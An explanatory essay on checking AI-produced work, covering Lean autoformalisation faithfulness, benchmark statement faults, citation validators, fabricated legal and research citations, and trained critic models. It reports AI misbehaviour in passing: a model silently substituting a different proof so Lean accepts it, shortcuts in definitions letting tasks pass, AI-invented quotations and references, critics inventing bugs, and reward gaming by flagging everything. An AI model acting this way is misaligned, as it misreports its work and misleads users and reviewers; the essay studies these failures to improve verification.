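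But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that confidence depends on what a community does. The Lean community vetted the definition in Mathlib, compared the theorem with it, wrote rival kernels and fixed the bugs that others reported. The social process has moved from individual proofs to the tools that check them, whereas De Millo, Lipton and Perlis assumed that each proof would need its own readers. Checking the tools is a better use of people's time, because a kernel is small and improving it benefits every later proof.

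Their objection remains stronger for ordinary software. Dozens of volunteers spent a day on the Riemann Hypothesis because it was famous, and the statement they had to compare was a single line that experts had already examined. The same kernels can check a proof about a company's invoicing program with almost no effort, but the program's specification may be hundreds of lines long, and perhaps only the AI that wrote it has read it.

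## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone has to write that statement first. Increasingly, this is done by *autoformalisation*, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical or technical text into a formal language such as Lean. If the translation is wrong, every later step can work correctly and the user still gets a result about a different statement from the one they meant.

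*Theory-Level Autoformalization* separates translating a theorem's statement from translating its proof. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or one that has little to do with the written proof.

### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In their deliberately wrong proof, they claim that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in this range.

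Both claims are false. At x = 0 the proposed formula gives −1, but p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the incorrect proof in Lean. The model found the correct factorisation and used that instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the written proof was right, although Lean had never checked that proof.

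This happens because an AI usually revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the new proof establishes the theorem, so it accepts a proof that fixes an error in the written argument without reporting it. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. The AI may also replace a correct argument. In another example, the model skipped a change of coordinates in a correct proof about matrices and produced a shorter proof that was also correct.

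An AI could translate the Lean proof back into English for comparison with the original. But someone would then have to check that this second translation was faithful.

### The Navier–Stokes formalisation

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. It released a paper and a Lean formalisation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that the result covers fluids driven by a smooth outside force, while most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one. A reader who saw only the headline could therefore misunderstand the claim even before it was translated into Lean.

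Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. One lemma concerns an operation N, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction. Given a function F, the lemma bounds the size of the function N⁻¹F that one gets by undoing this operation. The two versions are:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

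The difference comes from the proofs. The paper splits F into waves, each with a frequency k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, each wave has size at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Undoing N can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ, which leaves 1/|k|³. The paper then needs the sum of these bounds over all frequencies to be finite. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so any power greater than 2 is enough, and 3 works. The Lean proof uses a fourth power, so it needs the extra derivative.

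By this arithmetic, the paper's step looks sound. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code doesn't verify this step, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They found a larger mismatch in a bound on a term involving pressure, where the Lean version depends on an additional quantity and has a substantially different proof.

GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in about three minutes, although Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma or bound to examine. They say that checking the differences by hand is delicate and very time-consuming.

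### Whether the theorem is true and whether the argument is right

Neither mismatch would make the final theorem false. Bastounis and colleagues grant that Lean settles whether a theorem is true, provided its formal statement is faithful. The intermediate lemmas can differ from the paper's, because the kernel checks that the Lean lemmas lead to the theorem.

Showing that the written argument is right takes much more, because every definition, lemma and step in the Lean version has to correspond to its written counterpart. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the intended claim, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's route.

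OpenAI describes its code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers. The mismatches do not contradict this description if "results" means only the main theorems, but at least some of them do if it includes the lemmas. This matters because mathematicians reuse methods and intermediate results from papers, and someone who assumed that Lean had checked a written lemma might build on a false one. Bastounis and colleagues therefore argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

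### Why people can still read the statement

The statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem itself fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

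The kernel can check the millions of lines of proof, but Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a person still has to examine the definitions the statement uses. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, and it was easy for the Riemann Hypothesis because experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition. A new theory may need dozens of new definitions, some of which depend on others.

A mistake in one of these definitions can make a theorem trivial. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formalisation of gas physics in which a statement referred to a class of functions. A human reviewer noticed that, as defined, the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere. In another project, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. An axiom audit does not expose such a shortcut, because the proof uses no extra axiom.

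A statement can also have conditions that nothing satisfies. One problem in CombiBench, a Lean benchmark, involved the shortest period N after which a sequence repeats. An early translation required that no number smaller than N be a period. Those numbers included 0, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0, so no sequence met the condition. Lean would therefore accept any conclusion about sequences that met it.

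Software specifications can be impossible to satisfy too. The benchmark in *Vero* (2026) lets an AI agent submit a machine-checked proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. The simplest way to rule out this fault is to find one example that meets all the conditions.

Default values, like the one Mathlib assigns to the zeta function at 1, are harder to notice. In Lean, dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. The infimum (greatest lower bound) of a nonempty set of natural numbers is its smallest member, but Lean also defines the infimum of the empty set, as 0.

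Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and then sets r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean can take the infimum of the empty set, which makes n equal 0 and r equal 1. It will then prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, with no warning that r was never properly defined.

### The limit on automatic translation

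Bastounis and colleagues use a more general form of this example to prove that no program can always translate faithfully. They take equations built from whole numbers, a variable n and at least nine other variables by addition, subtraction and multiplication. For a given equation, they define n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution with natural numbers as the other variables. A faithful translator must refuse to translate if no such n exists.

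The translator may have to rule out infinitely many candidates to confirm that the equation has no solution for one value of n. To confirm that no such n exists, it must show that the equation has a solution for each of infinitely many values. The theorem is that no program can answer correctly for every equation of this kind, even if it could also determine whether any computer program eventually stops.

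Bastounis and colleagues obtain still harder versions of the problem by allowing more complicated definitions, and they summarise the result by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem". The theorem is less alarming than this summary, because it applies only to a translator that must handle every possible input, never make a mistake and always either translate or refuse. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". It also does not show how often the difficulty arises in ordinary mathematics, where mathematicians usually prove that an object exists before using it.

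A translator could also write "if such an n exists" into the formal statement. This would change the author's claim, but it would show the reader what still needed proof.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Benchmarks for theorem-proving AI are useful places to look for errors because they pair many formal statements with the problems they came from. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in total. The checkers flagged 4,833 possible faults and certified 398 of them mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample.

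Gusev and Bernal Neira accurately cite this audit as finding hundreds of certified defects, but the total can't be used as an error rate. Many benchmark versions share the same problems, and 208 of the certified faults came from a single benchmark, ProverBench, where the checkers found 199 uses of axioms. The full version of FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 certified faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per 100. This figure omits statements that are provable but mean the wrong thing, which such checkers generally cannot detect.

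These faults can make AI systems look worse or better than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. By contrast, an AI system called Aristotle appeared to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal statement was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof, so a surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

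Careful people make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements from a leading journal that people formalised and reviewed. AI models then audited the formalisations and found mistakes in 11 of them (22%). In seven other cases, the original journal paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem was false without it.

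However, AI auditors can produce many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of a set of known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better, but people reviewed the findings in the Annals project before changing anything.

The most disputed case is a Meta project described in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The project used thousands of AI agents to translate material from 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The blog 科研空间, in notes on the paper with the same title, gives the reported success rate as 71.3% of 4,007 target statements.

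Lean users soon challenged such figures in an online discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which the paper reported 56% and concluded that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized". For an algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the agents seemed to have proved only what Mathlib already contained.

Eigner and colleagues later say that the project contains many incorrect statements, but they cite Bastounis and colleagues, who cite this discussion, so these are not three independent findings. The evidence is the judgement of a few knowledgeable people about particular books, and it doesn't give an error rate for all 26. It is still a serious warning, because other AIs had done most of the checking for meaning. In June 2026, slides from Meta (2026) listed work with Lean experts on checking faithfulness as a next step.

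### An audit of what the checker checked

Eigner and colleagues turned the analysis by Bastounis and colleagues into a procedure for comparing a claim with the artefact that a tool checked. The *fidelity audit* has nine steps, and these are the central ideas:

1. **Freeze the claim.** Before running any tool, write down the author's exact words, the conditions, the conclusion and whether the written argument also needs checking. This prevents anyone from quietly substituting an easier claim.
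2. **Translate the artefact back literally.** Describe what the code or formal statement actually does, without using the builder's explanation, and compare this with the frozen claim.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** Alter a condition, constant or data item and run the check again. If the check still passes when the change should matter, the artefact did not use that item.
4. **Log every deviation.** A changed claim is critical, and a different quantity or an unchecked claim is major. A difference in form is minor if nobody has yet proved the two forms equivalent.
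5. **Leave ambiguous readings to a person.** If one reading could be true and another false, run both and let the person responsible for the claim decide which one was meant.

This proposal has had very little testing. Eigner and colleagues ran their tools on two short mathematical claims, including the maximum of 0.37 described earlier, but did not run the audit. They also describe a version of the tools for statistics but did not evaluate it. In their implementation, one AI writes the artefacts and back-translations and carries out the audit, so it can repeat the same misreading at every stage.

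The table applies the audit to the cubic theorem and to an invented statistical claim that people who took a course scored higher on a test than people who did not. Each group has 50 people, and the AI's script outputs p = 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the course makes no difference, and researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as support for a claim.

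| Step | Theorem | Statistical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the claim | p(x) ≥ 0 for every real x ≥ −1, and the written proof is right | Scores were higher in the course group, comparing all 100 people, with p < 0.05 |
| Translate back | The Lean proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)²(x + 1) | The script excludes three people who finished late and tests only whether the course group did better |
| Change one thing | Replacing −1 with −2 makes the theorem false, since p(−2) = −9 | Restoring the three people changes p from 0.03 to 0.04 |
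| Log the deviation | The written proof uses a different factorisation | The script used a different sample from the one in the claim |
| Ask a person | No ambiguity in the theorem | Should the test also count differences in the other direction? |
| Verdict | The theorem is true, but Lean checked a different proof | Undecided until someone answers the question |

For the theorem, the counterexample at −2 matters more than whether the altered Lean file compiles. A proof can stop compiling just because its author wrote it for the original number.

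The statistical question is whether to use a one-sided or a two-sided test. A one-sided test counts only results in which the course group did better, while a two-sided test also counts equally large differences in the other direction. In this example, the p-value is 0.04 with a one-sided test and 0.08 with a two-sided test, so the choice determines whether the data support the claim. Running the analysis in two separate statistics packages would not help decide which test to use, because both could compute either p-value correctly.

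The default rules that Eigner and colleagues propose would run both tests and let a person review the readings afterwards. This works well for deciding whether 0.37 was rounded, but it is risky in statistics because someone who has seen both p-values may choose the favourable one. The choice should come from an analysis plan written before anyone saw the results. Without such a plan, the report should give both values.

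## Citation validators

Proof assistants and statistics packages can check only claims that people can express as a formal statement or a calculation. Legal briefs and reports on medical treatments rely on sources instead, and citation validators check those sources. A real reference can have little to do with the claim it is cited for, just as a valid proof can prove the wrong theorem.

### Four questions about a citation

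| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A lookup in library or court databases |
| Are its details right, including any quoted words? | A lookup, plus a search of the source's text for quotations |
| Does it support the sentence? | A language model, or a person who reads the source |
| Is it a fair and sufficient source? | A reader who knows the field |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, similarly separates existence, support and adequacy. It notes that the citations an AI displays often show only that a source exists, and sometimes don't show even that.

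### Checking one sentence

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a one-paragraph letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they found four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the letter as a well-known example of miscitation, because many later papers cited it as evidence that opioids carry little risk of addiction.

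Suppose an AI writes: "Fewer than 1% of patients who take opioids at home for chronic pain become addicted (Porter and Jick, 1980), so doctors can prescribe them freely." A validator might handle this sentence as follows:

1. Extract the claim. The reference is meant to support only the first half of the sentence, so the validator drops the advice to doctors.
2. Resolve the reference. A database search finds the letter, and the authors and year match.
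3. Retrieve the text. The validator obtains the letter and selects the passages that bear on the claim.
4. Test the support. Four in 11,882 is about 0.03%, which is indeed below 1%, so a careless comparison would pass the claim. But the letter is about hospital patients and doesn't discuss people taking opioids at home.
5. Report the result, with the passage, so that a person can check it.

He, Wu and colleagues built a system that grades each citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. For example, citing a letter for a claim it never discusses is a major error, while citing it for a claim that stretches a real finding is a minor one. People can disagree about such cases. Three experts who graded 1,444 real citations reached an agreement score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

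A fault at any step can make the verdict wrong. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI answers to biomedical research questions, a bug initially reduced about 11% of the extracted claims to fragments of references. The AI judge had no claim to assess in these fragments, so it marked them as unsupported. Retrieval can fail even when an article is free. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, found that the American Meteorological Society's website blocked automated requests from Claude Code, although anyone can read the society's articles a year after publication. A validator that cannot read a source should report that, not that the source fails to support the claim.

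*ResearchQA* (2026) describes problems with both of the usual methods for checking quotations. An exact search can miss a genuine quotation because extracting text from a PDF introduces errors. Comparing passages by similarity of meaning avoids this problem, but it accepts invented quotations on the right topic.

### Fabricated references in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the best-known record of AI errors in court. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The vendor Vaquill reported that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 cases in the United States.

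The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications go unnoticed, courts don't mention all the ones they notice, and most state trial court decisions never reach the databases Charlotin can search.

The trend is less clear. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. Both can be true if the first quarter had exceptionally many cases, and recent figures may rise as more decisions are found.

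Legal Reader also gives a breakdown of 3,609 errors, produced by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents. In 53% the case did not exist, in 20% the quotation was false, and in 26% the filing misrepresented a real case. On these figures, a database lookup could catch about half the errors and a text search another fifth. Both checks would miss the remaining quarter. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, since courts and opponents can spot an invented case more easily than a misread one.

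The validator must also get the source from somewhere other than the AI that cited it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted what appeared to be copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000.

Three years later, a Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

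### Fabricated references in research papers

GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Its staff checked the references that the software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that they confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each of those 53 papers without catching the fabricated references.

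*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a much higher estimate for the same conference, with about one in twenty papers containing at least two likely fabricated references. Its definition of a fabricated reference includes real titles with a substantially wrong list of authors, and its tool, RefChecker, sends doubtful references to an automated web search.

Neither figure is definitive. *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that many checkers are closed commercial products whose results outsiders cannot reproduce, so it is hard to know how many fakes GPTZero missed. RefChecker may flag too many real references. In a separate test reported in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), it flagged 36 of 71 real references as problematic, though that test also covered minor errors that Russinovich and colleagues ignored.

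Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate the number of fabricated references across whole collections of papers rather than judging each reference individually. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the increase above it. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In August, an estimated 0.39% of references were fabricated on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts papers in the social sciences and law.

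Most of the affected papers had a few fake references among many real ones, so rejecting obviously careless papers would not solve the problem. Journals also caught few of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the suspect references were still there.

Badalova and Mayr also summarise an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit could not show whether an AI had invented each reference, because people who sell fake papers invent references too.

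### Real references that checkers reject

Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper. The greater burden is examining the flags by hand afterwards. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, a search produced 464 suspect references, of which careful manual checking confirmed only 30 as fabricated.

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Each tool caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 problematic references but flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real ones. Mistakes in extracting references from PDFs and gaps in the databases caused some of these false flags.

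Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested checkers on a much larger set of 2,526 references, with 14 kinds of error. The table applies their measured rates to 1,000 references, of which 20 are fake, a share they consider realistic for a conference. The cascade in the last row uses a program to compare each reference with databases, then a language model to check only the uncertain ones.

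| Checker | Fakes caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without lookups | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without lookups | 18 of 20 | 151 of 980 |
| GPT-5.1, with database lookups | 19 of 20 | 468 of 980 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without lookups | 18 of 20 | 688 of 980 |
| Cascade ending in Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 20 | 36 of 980 |

Giving a model access to databases did not reduce its false alarms. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details conflict with a record. The cascade works much better, but they treat its score as an upper bound because they developed its first stage alongside the benchmark.

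Models without lookups rely on what they learned in training, so they often reject papers too new for them to know. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test and 76% in a set from 2024 and 2025. Newer models will know those papers but will have the same difficulty with papers that appear after their own training.

The ranking of the tools also depends on what counts as fabricated. If a real paper cited with the wrong conference does not count, the database program on its own beats the cascade. Kim and colleagues report that conferences have not agreed on a definition.

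### Real sources that don't support the claim

Legal research companies have tried to prevent fabrication by having the AI retrieve documents from their databases before it answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on over 200 preregistered legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it falsely claimed that a source supported it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

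In one example, the LexisNexis tool described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A working link to the case would not have revealed this. These products have changed since 2024, so the rates may no longer apply, but checking links still has this limit.

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, measures the same problem in medical answers. It splits an AI's answer into statements and uses a language model to check each against the cited sources. The study covered seven models and 800 questions, and doctors checked a sample of the verdicts. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully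 supported.

Those models are also out of date. In *OpenBioRQ*, from June 2026, almost every cited source existed, but the main AI judge found that 15.9% of the real sources did not support the claim, and a second AI judge found 10.6%. Both figures may be too high, because the main judge read only titles and abstracts, and a small check by non-experts found fewer problems. A checker that tested only whether sources exist would still have passed nearly all of these citations.

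Some of these errors arise when several AI agents work on one report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces cases in which one agent invented a claim, a second copied it into its notes with links to real articles, and the finished report repeated it. In a related case, the final sentence matched the notes, and only a check against the original source revealed that its figures were unsupported. A validator therefore has to check the original source, not just an agent's notes.

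Tools that check whether a source supports a claim are still weak. He, Wu and colleagues scored theirs from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms and gives rare errors as much weight as common accurate citations. The best automatic version scored 0.69. When people prepared the claims and picked out the evidence, the best score was only 0.75, which means much of the difficulty lies in the final judgement. They tested mostly small, cheap models on 144 citations, and stronger models might do better. The system costs about 1.2 cents a citation, and they recommend using it to decide which citations an expert should read first.

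A checker's advertised accuracy can also depend on easy test examples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set a checker to catch 90% of mismatches between claims and unrelated passages from the same paper. At that setting, it caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported in another dataset. Real miscitations are harder to detect because the source is usually on the right subject.

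### What a supported citation can still hide

A citation can pass the first three questions and still mislead. Porter and Jick's letter contains the words "the development of addiction is rare", so a validator would confirm the quotation. But quoting only those words would leave out that the sentence was about hospital patients with no history of addiction.

An author could also cite ten later articles that describe the risk as low. If all ten rely on the letter, the validator marks ten citations as supported even though they rest on one set of data. Finding this out requires tracing each article's references back to the original evidence.

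Retraction is easier to check automatically, because publishers mark retracted papers and legal databases flag overruled cases. But a validator that only compares a sentence with the source's text will miss both, since the text may still support the sentence.

Often the source supports a weaker claim than the one in the text. A study may find that people who drink coffee live longer, while the text citing it says that coffee makes people live longer. A model can detect this if it checks the wording closely, but He, Wu and colleagues class overstated claims as minor errors, so a user who reads only the major ones will miss them. In medicine, the difference between correlation and cause can determine whether a treatment is worth giving.

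Missing evidence is the hardest problem, because a validator checks only the references it is given. Al Kalbani and colleagues measured omissions against a list of 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Five AI tools searched for these articles, and the best found 42. When one researcher signed in through a university library, the same tool found 82, so paywalls explained much of the gap. An AI that can read only free articles could cite each of them accurately and still miss contrary findings behind a paywall.

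Three tools wrongly classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions, even when given all 102 articles as files. Such a tool could make a claim look well supported by citing many articles that barely discuss it.

### What courts, journals and conferences require

Lawyers were responsible for their citations long before AI. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that lawyers have to read the cases an AI suggests. Some courts have added more specific rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one amendment that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Other courts require lawyers to label AI-generated material, but the legal journalist Joe Patrice expects these labels to become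 useless once almost every program includes AI. Penalties vary widely, from the $1,000 the Louisiana lawyer paid to the $109,700 in sanctions and costs that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, makes authors responsible for checking that they don't cite retracted articles as if they were still valid.

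Conferences have become much stricter. ACL (2026), a leading conference on language technology, rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged their references and people confirmed that some did not exist. It expects authors to confirm by hand that every source exists and is relevant. EMNLP, another conference in the field, arranged for GPTZero to scan every reference submitted in 2026 and for senior organisers to check the flags. One unverifiable reference can get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

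Researchers disagree about whether such penalties are fair. After the NeurIPS findings, the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asked what a single fake reference shows about the rest of a paper, and whether organisers should retract the paper or let the authors correct it. Nobody can have read a source that doesn't exist, but the paper's experiments may still be sound. The case for a severe penalty is stronger when the fake reference supports a central claim.

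These penalties are severe and the tools often reject real references, so it is essential that people confirm each flag. The scans also enforce only the easiest part of the rules. Citing a real but irrelevant paper breaks ACL's rule on relevance, but a search for nonexistent references will not find the violation.

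## AI models as critics of AI output

Deciding whether a source supports a sentence takes judgement, so citation validators usually leave that step to a language model. The same kind of model can look for errors in almost any work, including code without tests and proofs that nobody has formalised. It needs only instructions in ordinary language, not a formal specification. But it can miss errors or report ones that don't exist, and nobody can prove it sound.

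### Critics and judges

Suppose an AI rewrites the part of a booking system that decides whether two bookings for the same room overlap:

```
def overlap(a, b):
    return a.start <= b.start < a.end
```

The function checks whether booking b starts during booking a. If a runs from 9 to 11 and b from 10 to 12, it correctly returns true.

A critic model might report that the function returns false when a runs from 10 to 12 and b from 9 to 11, although both bookings need the room between 10 and 11. The programmer can confirm this in seconds by running the function on those times, and doesn't need to know how the critic found the error or how often it is wrong about other code. As with the certificates described earlier, checking the report takes much less work than finding the error.

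A judge model returns only a score, such as 8 out of 10. A programmer can't check that score by running anything, and can only decide whether to trust it based on how accurate the judge has been on similar code. A score of 3 would be a reason to suspect the code, but it would not help the programmer find the fault.

Critics are easier to trust only if their reports are specific. If a critic falsely reports that a function crashes when two bookings start at the same time, a programmer can disprove the report by running the function once. A warning that the function "may mishandle time zones" takes longer to deal with, because the programmer first has to work out what the error would be.

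If the programmer confirms an error that the critic reported, this proves that the code is wrong, even if the critic is unreliable. If the critic reports nothing, this is no more useful to the programmer than a high score from a judge, since the reliability of both depends on how often the model misses errors.

### How developers train critics

The most direct way to train a critic is to have it imitate people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI collected human-written criticisms of short summaries and trained language models to write similar ones. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The criticisms helped them find both accidental flaws and flaws that people had planted to mislead the reader.

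Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones with its ability to describe what was wrong. Their measurements suggest that even large models may recognise flaws that they do not describe. A user who accepts only specific criticisms may therefore lose some information that a judge's score would contain.

People can only label the errors they notice. CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, gets around this by training on errors whose location is already known:

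1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as a reviewer would.
2. The critic writes several criticisms of the altered code.
3. Contractors compare the criticisms, noting whether each one mentions the inserted bug and whether it contains invented problems or trivial complaints.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and its predictions serve as rewards in training the critic.

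For code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review the code. McAleese and colleagues then ran it on ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and it found hundreds of errors, even though most of that data was not code.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems it listed, and longer lists contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

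The same trade-off affects any critic trained with rewards for confirmed findings, whether the confirmation comes from a person, a failing test or a known bug. If the reward ignored false reports, the critic could earn the most reward by flagging every line.

### AI code review at scale

A reviewer that comments on every change in a large company has to be selective, or programmers will stop reading its comments. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes how the company built the reviewer in Codex, its coding tool, with this in mind. A comment is worth making only if

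P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm) > 0,

where P is the probability that the comment is right. Suppose that fixing a serious bug now saves an hour later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Then the reviewer should comment whenever P is above about 21%. For a minor fault that would cost only 6 minutes later, P has to be above about 94%. A good reviewer therefore reports doubtful but serious problems and keeps quiet about most small ones.

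OpenAI found that the reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code. In the booking example, the function works if the rest of the program always sorts bookings by starting time before calling `overlap`, because `a` then never starts after `b`. A reviewer that saw only the changed lines would report an error that could not occur.

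By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI reported these figures about its own product, and the percentage is only a rough measure of accuracy, because authors may act on wrong comments or ignore correct ones. It also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed, which matter more at firms like the one He and colleagues studied, where people had stopped reviewing about a third of pull requests.

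### Grading written proofs

A written proof can't be run like code to test a criticism of it. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that lists the problems in a proof and then scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scores 0. At first, training rewarded the model mainly for matching experts' scores.

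This allowed the model to give the right score for the wrong reason. For example, the faulty proof from the section on formal statements factorises p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². A model could correctly point out that this formula gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. It could also object that x + 1 might be negative, which is impossible because the theorem covers only x ≥ −1. Either criticism could accompany a score of 0, and a reward based only on the score would be the same for both.

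Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They call this *meta-verification*. Including its result in the reward raised the second model's average rating of the criticisms' quality from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate.

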